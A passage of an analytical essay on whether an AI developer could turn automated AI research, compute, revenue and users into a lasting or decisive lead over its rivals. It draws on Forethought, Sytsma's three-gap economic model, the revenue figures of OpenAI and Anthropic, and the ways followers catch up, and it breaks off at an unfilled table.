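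A speed-up of four is on the low side of Forethought's estimates. With the median estimate of eight, the gap would be 24 months when the follower automated. In practice, automation would probably arrive in stages, so the gap would open more gradually, but it would still equal the leader's progress over the past three months.

The example assumes that the two developers have equal chips, that the follower neither learns from the leader nor buys access to its AI, and that the leader never pauses for safety checks.

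### What happens if software reaches a ceiling?

Software can't improve forever on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought guesses that efficiency could rise 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI that could fully automate AI research before reaching the limit. It equates that gain with 6 to 16 years of recent progress, but calls the estimate massively uncertain.

Suppose the ceiling is six years of progress away at the former pace and the speed-up doubles every three months, as in the table. The leader reaches the ceiling after a little over eight months, when the follower is 42 months behind, measured at the former pace. The follower reaches it three months later, which closes the gap. If the ceiling is 16 years away, the leader takes about four months longer to reach it, and the gap peaks at around eight and a half years before closing three months later.

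In these examples, progress stops abruptly at the ceiling, but in Forethought's model, r falls with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. The leader therefore slows down before reaching it, and the follower starts catching up sooner.

If software progress has a ceiling, the leader has a limited time to turn its better software into a more lasting advantage. It could use those months to prepare an attack or to earn money and buy chips. If it had twice as many chips as its rivals once they caught up, it could still run twice as many copies of equally good software.

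Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expects research to get harder as a given approach nears its limit, but a new kind of model could raise that limit and start another burst of acceleration. The leader might make that discovery, but so might a follower while the leader is still working on the old approach.

Better chips would raise the limit too. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, where discoveries in one can help the others. In the paper's simulation, complete automation of software research and 5 percent automation in the other sectors lead to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. No economy can grow infinitely, but the result suggests that a slowdown in software need not end the acceleration. Six years would also be long enough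 for a follower a few months behind to automate its own research.

### How much of the research does AI do already?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how work at the company changed as its AI model, Claude, improved. Until 2023 people wrote code themselves. They then began copying short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could write and edit entire files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude now writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company previewed its coding agent.

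Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that lines of code added per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This doesn't mean research is eight times faster, because AI can write more lines than a person would for the same job, and engineers may now write code for small tasks they would once have skipped.

Estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, staff said AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A study of experienced programmers a year earlier found that AI slowed them down.

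Anthropic has also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. This comparison is more relevant than a count of lines, because choosing what to try next is part of what researchers call taste. However, Anthropic was testing its own model, and making single decisions well is easier than running a research programme.

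Other tests give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complicated debugging. In one study they cite, reviewers rated AI research ideas highly compared with human ones. Another found that AI had weaknesses in choosing ideas and carrying them out.

The share of OpenAI's research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. OpenAI did not give the starting share, so the final share could still be small. A chart from an OpenAI report, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. These figures show that researchers find AI worth using, but they measure research inputs rather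 than output.

People can also become the bottleneck. Reviewing code already limits how much Anthropic gains from writing it faster, according to the news site The Decoder. If review took a fifth of the total time and AI did everything else instantly, the work would go only five times faster. To go faster than that, Anthropic would have to speed up review or do less of it.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to overcome such limits soon. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he says he thinks a model could train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, though he does not expect this in 2026. He is more confident about small models than about leading ones, which cost far more and take the work of many people. Cunningham and colleagues report that he also gives a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. They compare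 this with a 2025 survey on effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predictions, gave 8 percent. Both forecasts could be reasonable, because Clark was predicting automation and the survey asked about acceleration.

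### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues use these figures to check whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In their calibration, tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. For acceleration to sustain itself, a seven-point gain would have to triple research productivity, or raise it by about 15 percent per point.

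Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. A fourfold gain in productivity over those 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, tripling algorithmic efficiency makes researchers only about 1.9 times as productive. The loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be to keep each round of improvement from being smaller than the last.

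The true figure could be lower than 9 percent, because the fourfold gain was reported by staff and comes from the system card of a different model, Mythos Preview. It also describes only people's work, and research needs chips too. But the recent figure could also be higher, because 9 percent is an average over the whole period and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If the first eight points made researchers 20 percent more productive and the next eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 15 percent, right at the threshold. OpenAI researchers' spending on agents has also roughly quadrupled since June, so a calculation based on an April figure may already be out of date.

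Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. The calculation is therefore evidence against a runaway loop in the period it covers, but only weak evidence about the next generation of models.

AI might also speed up only some parts of AI research. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's compute by a factor of ten reduces the total by 45%, and even eliminating the step would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress is fast until the other step becomes the bottleneck. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that helps improve an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones.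 A follower with a similar agent could find the same improvements soon afterwards.

Even a sustained acceleration could be limited to some kinds of work. AI improves most easily at tasks whose results it can check quickly, such as coding and parts of mathematics. The leader could pull far ahead in these while staying close to its rivals in work that is harder to check. How much this would help it dominate them would depend on whether the narrow skills led to broader ones, for example through a discovery that let AI learn new tasks from very few examples.

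### What if rivals automate at nearly the same time?

The leader is unlikely to be alone in automating its research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay, describes all the major American developers as already automating large parts of their research and engineering. It predicts that each developer's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, with AI making up nearly all of it.

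The gap is smaller if developers automate research at almost the same time, but a large speed-up can offset this. If the follower is two weeks behind and research becomes four times faster, the gap equals only about two months of progress at the old pace. If research becomes 32 times faster, the top of Forethought's range, the gap equals almost 15 months. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a small difference in technical skill could become a large difference in effective capability and power.

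A follower that automates its research on the same day as the leader can still fall further behind if it gains less speed. Suppose two developers start level and automate together, but one becomes four times faster and the other only three times. After a year, the faster one is ahead by what used to be 12 months of progress, and the slower one would need four months to reach the same point. Both figures keep growing even if neither developer speeds up again. A developer might gain more because it had more chips, better AI or fewer delays in turning a discovery into a new model.

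Burtsev's model shows why those delays matter. He compares how strongly better AI improves later research with how quickly research gets harder, and calls the ratio a reproduction number, as in epidemiology. When the number is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. If it is 2, gains can at most double each cycle, however much research a developer does, so shortening the cycle from six months to three lets them double twice as often. Only the part of a gain that survives testing, review and training counts, so a developer that is better at these steps could beat a rival with equally good AI.

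He simulates three closed laboratories that share little. The leader's reproduction number starts at exactly 1, the others' start lower, and the gaps between them gradually widen. In another simulation, three developers share a great deal and can sustain acceleration only together. Suppose each gain at one of two developers leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large there and 0.5 times as large at the other. If both gain 1, each then gains a further 1.1. If they stop sharing, each gains only a further 0.6, and the acceleration ends.

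A leader that kept everything secret might therefore slow itself down if it had been relying on others to build on its ideas. But if its own reproduction number were above 1, it could keep accelerating without their help. Burtsev chose his numbers to illustrate these mechanisms and did not estimate them from data, so we can't use his simulations to judge which kind of leader is more likely.

Outsiders may also find it hard to tell who automated first. Willison noticed that spending on agents at OpenAI jumped in late July, and his best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI was using its best model for research for weeks before its rivals could try it. Two companies that release similar models in the same month could still have started using them internally weeks apart.

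## Do compute, revenue and users compound into a lasting lead?

A developer might also make its lead last through its customers. People who use an AI system reveal where it fails, which can help the developer build a better system and attract more users. Those users also bring in revenue, which the developer can spend on chips to serve still more people. Both feedback loops could work even if people went on doing all the research.

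Earlier technologies had similar loops, and rivals caught up anyway. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND newsletter post, gives Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors as examples. It adds that matching the leader's AI models is different from matching its economy. For example, a follower with far fewer chips would get much less work out of equally good models.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a post summarising a longer report of the same name, Sytsma (2026) models two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and works out when the leader's head start fades and when it grows. He says the leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback within the economy keeps widening the gap and the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. This is weaker than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, because the richer bloc need not be able to coerce anyone.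 Sytsma leaves open whether wealth on that scale would lead to political or military dominance.

### The three gaps

The model follows three gaps between the blocs. The technology gap, Δx, is how much more productive the leader's technology makes a unit of labour, whether human or AI. The deployment gap, Δz, is how much further AI has expanded the leader's effective workforce. The hardware gap, Δh, is how much more AI labour the leader's chips, data centres and power supply can support. Sytsma gives each gap an equation for its rate of change:

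rate of change of Δx = φ + λx Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

rate of change of Δz = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ × (the amount by which Δz exceeds Δh, if it does)

rate of change of Δh = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh

Δy is the gap in income per person.

| Parameter | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast the technology gap closes by itself (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
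| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader's wider use of AI speeds up its technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology speeds up deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income speeds up the building of hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
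| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |

In the first equation, the leader learns only from the AI it runs, so a hardware shortage limits the learning term. In the second, better technology leads people to use more AI, until deployment exceeds what the hardware can support and τ reduces it. In the third, a richer bloc builds hardware faster, while its follower invests and imitates to close the gap.

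If investment responds quickly to higher productivity, the income gap is Δx + Δz when hardware is plentiful and Δx + Δh when it is short. Sytsma also models investment that responds slowly. When hardware is plentiful, a slow response delays a growing income gap but can't prevent it.

All the gaps are natural logarithms of ratios. A gap of 0 means the blocs are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Doubling the gap squares the ratio, so a leader that is twice as rich becomes four times as rich after one doubling and 16 times as rich after two.

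### When the lead feeds itself

If λx is positive, the leading bloc's better technology directly helps it improve that technology further, and the gap grows whatever the other parameters are. This is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion. If λx is negative, methods spread to the follower fast enough to close the technology gap unless something else sustains it. The lead can then grow only if one of the loops is strong enough.

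With plentiful hardware, the lead grows if

βρ > λx λz

The left side is the strength of the learning loop, in which use improves technology and better technology increases use. The right side measures how fast the two gaps close by themselves. When hardware is short, deployment can't exceed what the chips will support, and the lead grows if

βμ > λx (λh + μ)

Here the loop runs from income to hardware, then to learning and back to income. μ also appears on the right because extra hardware raises income directly, and that income pays for still more hardware.

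Sytsma gives several sets of illustrative values. In the "stable gap" set, the loops are moderate. In the "development flywheel" set, every gap closes faster by itself, but the loops are much stronger.

| | Stable gap | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| λx, λz and λh | −0.15 each | −0.20 each |
| β | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| ρ | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| μ | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Plentiful hardware: βρ against λx λz | 0.08 against 0.0225, so the lead grows | 0.81 against 0.04, so the lead grows |
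| Scarce hardware: βμ against λx (λh + μ) | 0.010 against 0.015, so the lead fades | 0.09 against 0.02, so the lead grows |

One trip around the hardware loop shows why the results differ. With the stable-gap values, a technology gap of 1 brings in enough income to sustain a hardware gap of 0.5. The extra use that this hardware allows sustains a technology gap of only 0.67, so a third of the lead is lost. With the flywheel values, a technology gap of 1 sustains a hardware gap of 1, which sustains a technology gap of 4.5.

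Only the hardware shortage keeps the stable-gap lead from growing, and even with the shortage, the lead fades slowly. Once the gaps settle into their long-run proportions, they take about 32 years to halve, which is why the lead looks stable in Sytsma's 20-year simulation. With the flywheel values and scarce hardware, the gaps double every four and a half years. A leading bloc that was twice as rich as its follower would be 16 times as rich about nine years later.

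### Four thousand simulated races

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma draws them at random from the ranges in the first table. He gives the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then fades, and follows both blocs until year 20. He tests each head start with both fast and slow investment, which makes eight combinations. The counts in his results imply 500 runs for each combination, or 4,000 in all.

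The lead eventually fades in 20 to 24 percent of the runs, however long the head start lasts. In the rest it grows, and in about half of all runs the leading bloc's income is at least a hundred times the follower's by year 20. If the blocs started with equal incomes, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to build a hundredfold lead in 20 years.

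| Length of head start | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap, fast investment | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46 percent | 39 percent |
| 6 months | 53 percent | 45 percent |
| 12 months | 57 percent | 46 percent |
| 24 months | 62 percent | 58 percent |

A longer head start therefore makes an extreme gap more likely within 20 years but has almost no effect on whether the lead grows at all, which depends on the strength of the feedback loops.

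Of the 2,024 runs that reach a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) have a positive λx, and these take about ten years on average to get there. The hardware loop accounts for 80 of the other runs and the learning loop for two, and both groups take longer. Sytsma explains that a leader whose lead grows through learning soon needs more chips than it has, and the hardware loop then determines how fast it pulls ahead.

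He concludes that a decisive economic advantage is a robust possibility but not inevitable. His results barely change if he lowers capital's share of income from 30 to 10 percent, or the threshold from a hundredfold gap to a fiftyfold one.

### What the percentages depend on

The choice of range for λx matters far more. Sytsma draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in 62.5 percent of runs on average. In those runs, the positive value guarantees before the simulation starts that the lead will grow. Eth and Davidson put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at only 30 to 60 percent, even assuming full automation of AI research.

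Based on Sytsma's counts, about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have a positive λx, and 78 percent of those reach a hundredfold gap. In the other 1,500 or so, where technology spreads to the follower, the lead still grows in about 44 percent of runs but reaches a hundredfold in only 5 or 6 percent. If λx were positive in 30 percent of runs and everything else stayed the same, the overall share reaching a hundredfold gap would fall from 51 percent to 27 percent. If it were positive in 10 percent, the share would be 13 percent.

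The upper limit of 0.50 is also hard to justify. Sytsma assumes that software progress doubled efficiency every six months before automation, and that automation makes this progress four times faster, but only for the leader. He then counts half of software progress as relevant to the wider economy and assumes the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after rivals copy the rest. The result, about 0.5, is the amount by which Δx would grow each year. But λx in his equation is the yearly growth per unit of Δx, so the gap grows faster as it gets larger. The two are equal only when Δx is 1, which means the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as its rivals'.

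For larger gaps, the equation soon gives absurd results. With λx at 0.5 and no other feedback, a leader whose technology was 65 percent better would be ahead by a factor of about 10^32 after ten years. Sytsma describes the linear equations as an approximation around a reference point, and a hundredfold gap is too far from that point for them to be accurate.

In Sytsma's model, the follower's efforts to catch up also don't get stronger as it falls further behind. A follower has more to copy when the gap is large, and Sytsma acknowledges that this might speed up diffusion. Suppose a technology gap would otherwise grow by 10 percent a year, but catching up reduces that growth by 5 percentage points for every unit of Δx. The gap would stop growing when Δx reached 2, with the leader's technology about seven times as good as the follower's. Sytsma notes that with an effect like this, fewer leads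 would grow, and those that did would level off at a very large but finite size. Bostrom, however, doubted that diffusion keeps getting stronger as the gap widens.

Many of the growing leads are small. Among runs in which the lead grows but never reaches a hundredfold, the leading bloc is on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower in year 20. A head start in the middle of Sytsma's range would produce a similar gap in technology within six months, making the leader's about 1.3 times as good. The definition of a decisive economic advantage depends on whether the gap is growing, so it includes leads that might take a century to become important.

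For the hardware loop, if we take the middle of every range, and −0.15 for λx so that technology spreads, βμ is 0.026 and λx (λh + μ) is 0.028. A slightly higher β would turn a fading lead into a growing one. Sytsma based the range for λz on how quickly people adopted smartphones, and the range for λh on how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. But he had no data for β and ρ, and let them vary from no effect to a dominant one. We can use the simulations to identify which measurements would settle the question, but their percentages are not probabilities that a real leader would pull away.

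### Can a follower break the loop?

Sytsma also tests a follower that responds only once the leading bloc is five times as rich. One response, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and to the supply chains it needs to build more hardware. The other, ecosystem containment, tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access. He applies these responses only to runs that would otherwise reach a hundredfold gap.

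| Response at a fivefold gap | Runs kept below a hundredfold gap, λx positive | Runs kept below a hundredfold gap, λx negative |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3 percent | 30 percent |
| Medium denial | 6 percent | 68 percent |
| Strong denial | 12 percent | 93 percent |
| Weak containment | 0.3 percent | 10 percent |
| Medium containment | 0.6 percent | 15 percent |
| Strong containment | 0.8 percent | 19 percent |

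When technological progress is self-reinforcing, even strong denial delays a hundredfold gap by little more than a year on average. Acting earlier helps, but strong denial still prevents only about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps in these runs. When technology spreads, strong denial usually works even at a fivefold gap, though the right-hand column covers only about 80 runs.

Sytsma takes this to mean that followers have little power over an intelligence explosion once it is under way. The results may reflect how he models the followers' response as much as any real lack of power. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so it can turn λx negative only in runs where λx started below 0.06. Values between 0 and 0.06 make up about an eighth of the positive range, close to the 12 percent of runs in which strong denial succeeds. A follower able to steal the leader's models or sabotage its research might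 reduce λx by much more.

Denial also requires the follower to control something the leader needs. In the current competition between countries, the leader is the one restricting chip sales to its main follower.

### Export controls as a way to keep the lead

Dario Amodei defended those restrictions in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that seemed to match leading American ones at much lower cost, and some people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei argued that they mattered more than ever. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he writes that companies in the US and other democracies must have better models than China's "if we want to prevail". If China could not get enough chips to match the strongest models, the US and its allies would be ahead for a time. They could then use AI to help build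 better AI, which might make their temporary lead durable.

Sytsma's second condition suggests that controls could help even without that last step. If controls make the follower close the hardware gap more slowly, so that λh goes from −0.15 to −0.10, and the other stable-gap values stay the same, the right side of the condition drops from 0.015 to 0.0075. That is less than the 0.010 on the left, so the lead grows instead of fading.

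But the lead grows very slowly. If the leading bloc starts out twice as rich as its follower and the gaps have settled into their long-run proportions, it would be 2.4 times as rich after 20 years with the controls and 1.6 times as rich without them. That difference is real but far too small for dominance. Controls on this scale would matter more for giving the leader time to reach the acceleration that Amodei had in mind, which corresponds to λx turning positive while the leader is still ahead.

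The example assumes the follower doesn't respond. A country that can't buy chips has a stronger reason to develop its own, and Sytsma lists investment by competitors and new suppliers among the things that reduce a hardware lead. A follower may also learn to get more out of the chips it has. The RAND post describes DeepSeek's model as an apparent case of this, since the company worked under export controls and gained more from efficiency than from extra compute.

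Export controls also don't give any company in the leading country an advantage over its domestic rivals. To pull ahead of the others, an American developer would have to rely on its own chips, customers and income.

### Rivals who rent each other chips

Sytsma's blocs each have their own income and build their own hardware, but AI companies depend on one another much more. Anthropic rents most of its computing power, and several of its suppliers are also its competitors or shareholders. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, which covers the company's filing for its late-2026 public share sale, Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade, including at least $110 billion to Amazon, about $114.5 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total at roughly $800 billion.

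Google develops its own frontier models but has also committed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, rents Anthropic access to its Colossus data centres for $1.25 billion a month, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Either side can end that contract with 90 days' notice.

OpenAI is in a similar position. Close to half of its $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which is also one of its main investors, according to press reports relayed in Cape Fear Advisors' newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

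This weakens the hardware loop for a company. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so about 59 cents of each dollar of revenue went to compute. Much of that money went to companies that can spend the profit on their own AI, whereas in Sytsma's model the leader's income never pays for the follower's hardware.

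Hardware owners may be better placed to benefit from the loop than the developers who rent from them. The owners earn money whichever model customers prefer, and when chips are scarce they can decide who gets them. But long contracts limit the owners' freedom to favour their own models, and also constrain the developers. Many of Anthropic's commitments can't be cancelled, or require payment whether or not it uses the capacity, so it would still owe the money if its revenue fell.

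Investor funding further weakens the link between a company's income and how much hardware it can buy. OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was $20.9 billion, more than its revenue of $13.1 billion, but it kept expanding because investors expected it to earn the money back later. A company that is behind can therefore keep buying compute as long as investors expect a return. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) described Anthropic as the leader but warned that its lead "could be fleeting", particularly because Google was planning to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure.

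Outside money could also strengthen the loop. If investors decided that one developer was sure to win, they might give it far more than it could earn and stop funding the rest. That had not happened by late 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* puts Anthropic's market value at $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading, when private investors valued OpenAI at about $1.27 trillion.

### How OpenAI lost its lead in revenue

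OpenAI had the users and revenue that should have started both loops. It released ChatGPT in 2022, and no imitator has become as popular. In 2025 its revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's. If users and revenue compounded into a lasting lead, OpenAI should have moved further ahead in 2026.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it exceeded OpenAI's for the first time, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was up 1,368 percent on a year earlier, according to the news report *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

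| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | $4.6 billion | 0.35 times |
| First quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | about $4.7 billion | 0.8 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | about $11.6 billion | 1.7 times |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $16.8 billion | 1.7 times |

These figures are only roughly comparable. OpenAI has not published its quarterly results, so its 2026 figures come from The Information, as reported by Asianet Newsable. Anthropic's figures for the first two quarters are calculated from its half-year total of $16.29 billion and its reported growth of 45 percent in the third quarter. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*, Anthropic records the full value of sales through cloud providers, while OpenAI subtracts the provider's share. The table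 therefore exaggerates Anthropic's lead.

Run rates, which scale up recent revenue to a full year, show a similar pattern. In October PYMNTS put OpenAI's at close to $50 billion. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, reports that Anthropic's was $81 billion in November and that the company warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply. Run rates are a poor guide to a market that changes this quickly, because recent revenue may not hold for a full year.

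Even allowing for the accounting, a company with about a third of its rival's revenue overtook it within months. That can't happen in Sytsma's model. If the leading bloc starts level or ahead in technology, deployment and hardware, the follower can approach it but never pass it in any of the three. This is a smaller fault in a model of blocs than in a model of firms, because whole economies change places much less often than companies do. But it makes the simulations little help in judging whether a company can hold on to first place.

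OpenAI led while chatbots were the main business, and Anthropic overtook it when coding agents became the largest source of revenue. OpenAI's experience with hundreds of millions of chatbot conversations did not keep it ahead in programming. Learning from users may still give a developer a strong advantage within one type of product. If so, the work that programmers give Anthropic's agents should now be widening its lead in coding.

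Third-quarter results show little sign of a compounding lead so far. OpenAI's revenue grew by about 49 percent and Anthropic's by 45, so Anthropic's lead grew in dollars but not in percentage terms. OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled, helped by discounts meant to undercut Anthropic, and use of its programming agent grew rapidly. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slowdown partly on its models, saying that users disliked several of its releases but were impressed by OpenAI's Astra.

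Customers respond quickly to a better model, so Sytsma's ρ seems to be high. A high ρ strengthens the learning loop while the leader has the best model, but it also lets a rival take the leader's customers soon after releasing a better one. The biggest customers also account for an unusually large share of sales, most of the heaviest users are software engineers, and many have begun switching to cheaper models.

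Revenue might also be the wrong measure. Vinod Khosla, who has a financial interest as an early investor in OpenAI, argues that the number of tokens a company processes (the small pieces of text that models read and write) is a better guide to who will lead in the long run. He says OpenAI is gaining share by pricing its tokens lower. His measure is closer to deployment in Sytsma's model, where the leader learns from use whether or not that use is profitable. A company could give up income to gain users, which would strengthen the learning loop but weaken the hardware loop.

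In revenue forecasts for 2030, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is far ahead of the other. Two investment banks have projected Anthropic's annual revenue, Goldman Sachs at $636 billion and William Blair at $414 billion, and OpenAI told investors it was aiming for $446 billion. These figures may overstate both companies' prospects, because Goldman led Anthropic's share sale and OpenAI's figure is its own target.

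Anthropic doesn't seem to expect revenue and users alone to keep it ahead. As Mowshowitz reads its filing, the core of its business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails.

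## How quickly do rivals catch up?

Rivals usually catch up within months. By most recent measurements, the best Chinese models and the best models that anyone can download are each four to eight months behind the American frontier. The leading American companies are closer to each other than that. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, a leader would have to pull away faster than its rivals can catch up, or block the ways they learn from it.

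### Learning from papers, people and products

Rivals can read whatever a developer publishes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that developers released 65.7 percent of new foundation models (large general-purpose models) as open-source in 2023, up from 44.4 percent in 2022. A leader can withhold its own work, but it can't stop others from sharing theirs. American companies now keep their best models closed, while Epoch AI notes that nearly all the leading Chinese models are free to download.

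Matching an existing model's abilities also gets cheaper over time. Abiri cites an estimate that matching GPT-3, OpenAI's best model of 2020, cost $4.6 million that year but only $450,000 two years later, a fall of about 70 percent a year. At that rate, a follower seven months behind would pay half what the leader paid. Secrecy wouldn't stop this altogether, because cheaper chips account for part of the fall. But the leader's costs fall too, and the leader can spend the savings on a stronger model.

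Researchers also take what they know to their next employer. Abiri cites 2024 figures showing that a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the previous year. Trade-secret law can stop them from passing on a specific secret, but not from using their general skill or their sense of which approaches tend to work. A leader could pay people more to stay. It could also divide up the work so that few people know the whole method, but this would slow its research. Or it could ask staff to sign contracts that ban them from joining a competitor, but California, where many leading developers are based, refuses to enforce most of these.

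Abiri adds that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had been undergraduates in China. This suggests that many people could take American methods to Chinese companies, but the figure doesn't measure how many do.

When a company releases a product, it shows rivals what is possible, even if it publishes nothing and loses no staff. Suppose only one of ten plausible ways to build something works, and each takes two months to test. A developer that tries them in random order will need 11 months on average, but a rival that can tell which one worked will need two.

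The best-known example is OpenAI's o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024 and explained the general idea, but kept most of the details secret. A little over four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. On Epoch's capabilities index, R1 scores 139.7, compared with 135.8 for the preview and 142.7 for the full version of o1, which came out in December 2024. Chinese developers took longer to catch up with the full version. None of their models scored higher than it until July 2025, seven months after its release. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea before the preview came out, so we can't tell how much time o1 saved it.

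Abiri says that DeepSeek matched o1 for $6 million in training costs, when American companies were spending roughly $100 million. He adds that DeepSeek's full development cost was probably much higher. His source for the $6 million appeared three weeks before DeepSeek released R1, so the figure must refer to an earlier model.

To keep rivals from learning what is possible, a leader would have to hide its products as well as its methods, which would leave it with nothing to sell.

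### Copying models and getting chips

In distillation, a follower buys access to the leader's model, asks it a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This saves much of the work of producing good training data. The leader can hide its model's reasoning, limit how much each customer may ask, and ban accounts that seem to be collecting training data, but a follower can open many accounts and make its questions look like those of other customers. The leader can prevent distillation completely only by refusing to sell access to its model.

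A model distilled from another model's answers may be weak at whatever the original refuses to do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, including a test based on 41 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser, and suggests that distillation may be the reason. If American models refuse most requests for help with attacks, a rival can't collect many good answers to learn from. But Moonshot may simply have put less effort into these skills, so the result doesn't prove that it used distillation.

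A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, gets the whole model at once. In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA, and other developers soon built many new models from it. A security breach at OpenAI the same year exposed details of its AI development. A thief with stolen weights would match the leader only until the leader's next model, because the weights don't include the method that produced them. They would help the thief much more if the model could do AI research, since the thief would then have the leader's automated researchers.

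A developer can make a model's weights harder to steal by giving very few people access to them and limiting how fast data can leave the machines that store them. This is easier for a model that runs in one building than for one that serves customers from data centres around the world.

A follower also needs chips to use what it learns. When the US restricted chip exports, Chinese companies stockpiled chips, rented computing power through cloud services and sped up work on their own chips, according to Abiri. Companies can also smuggle chips in through third countries. The US could check more carefully where chips end up and restrict cloud access, but it has much less control over the chips China makes itself.

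Abiri cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign that the controls had harmed innovation. But a chip company can be innovative without making enough chips for a frontier developer, and Abiri puts American AI computing capacity at about ten times China's.

### Who has been in first place?

Epoch AI identified the highest-scoring model on its index for each day since March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 stayed in first place for 352 days. Another 17 models took the top spot between February 2024 and June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead among them was o1's, at 98 days.

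These short leads make the race look more open than it was, because the model that took the lead often came from the company that already held it. Epoch AI also lists the developer and release date of each record-setting model, so we can calculate how long each company stayed ahead.

| Company | Took first place | Model | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
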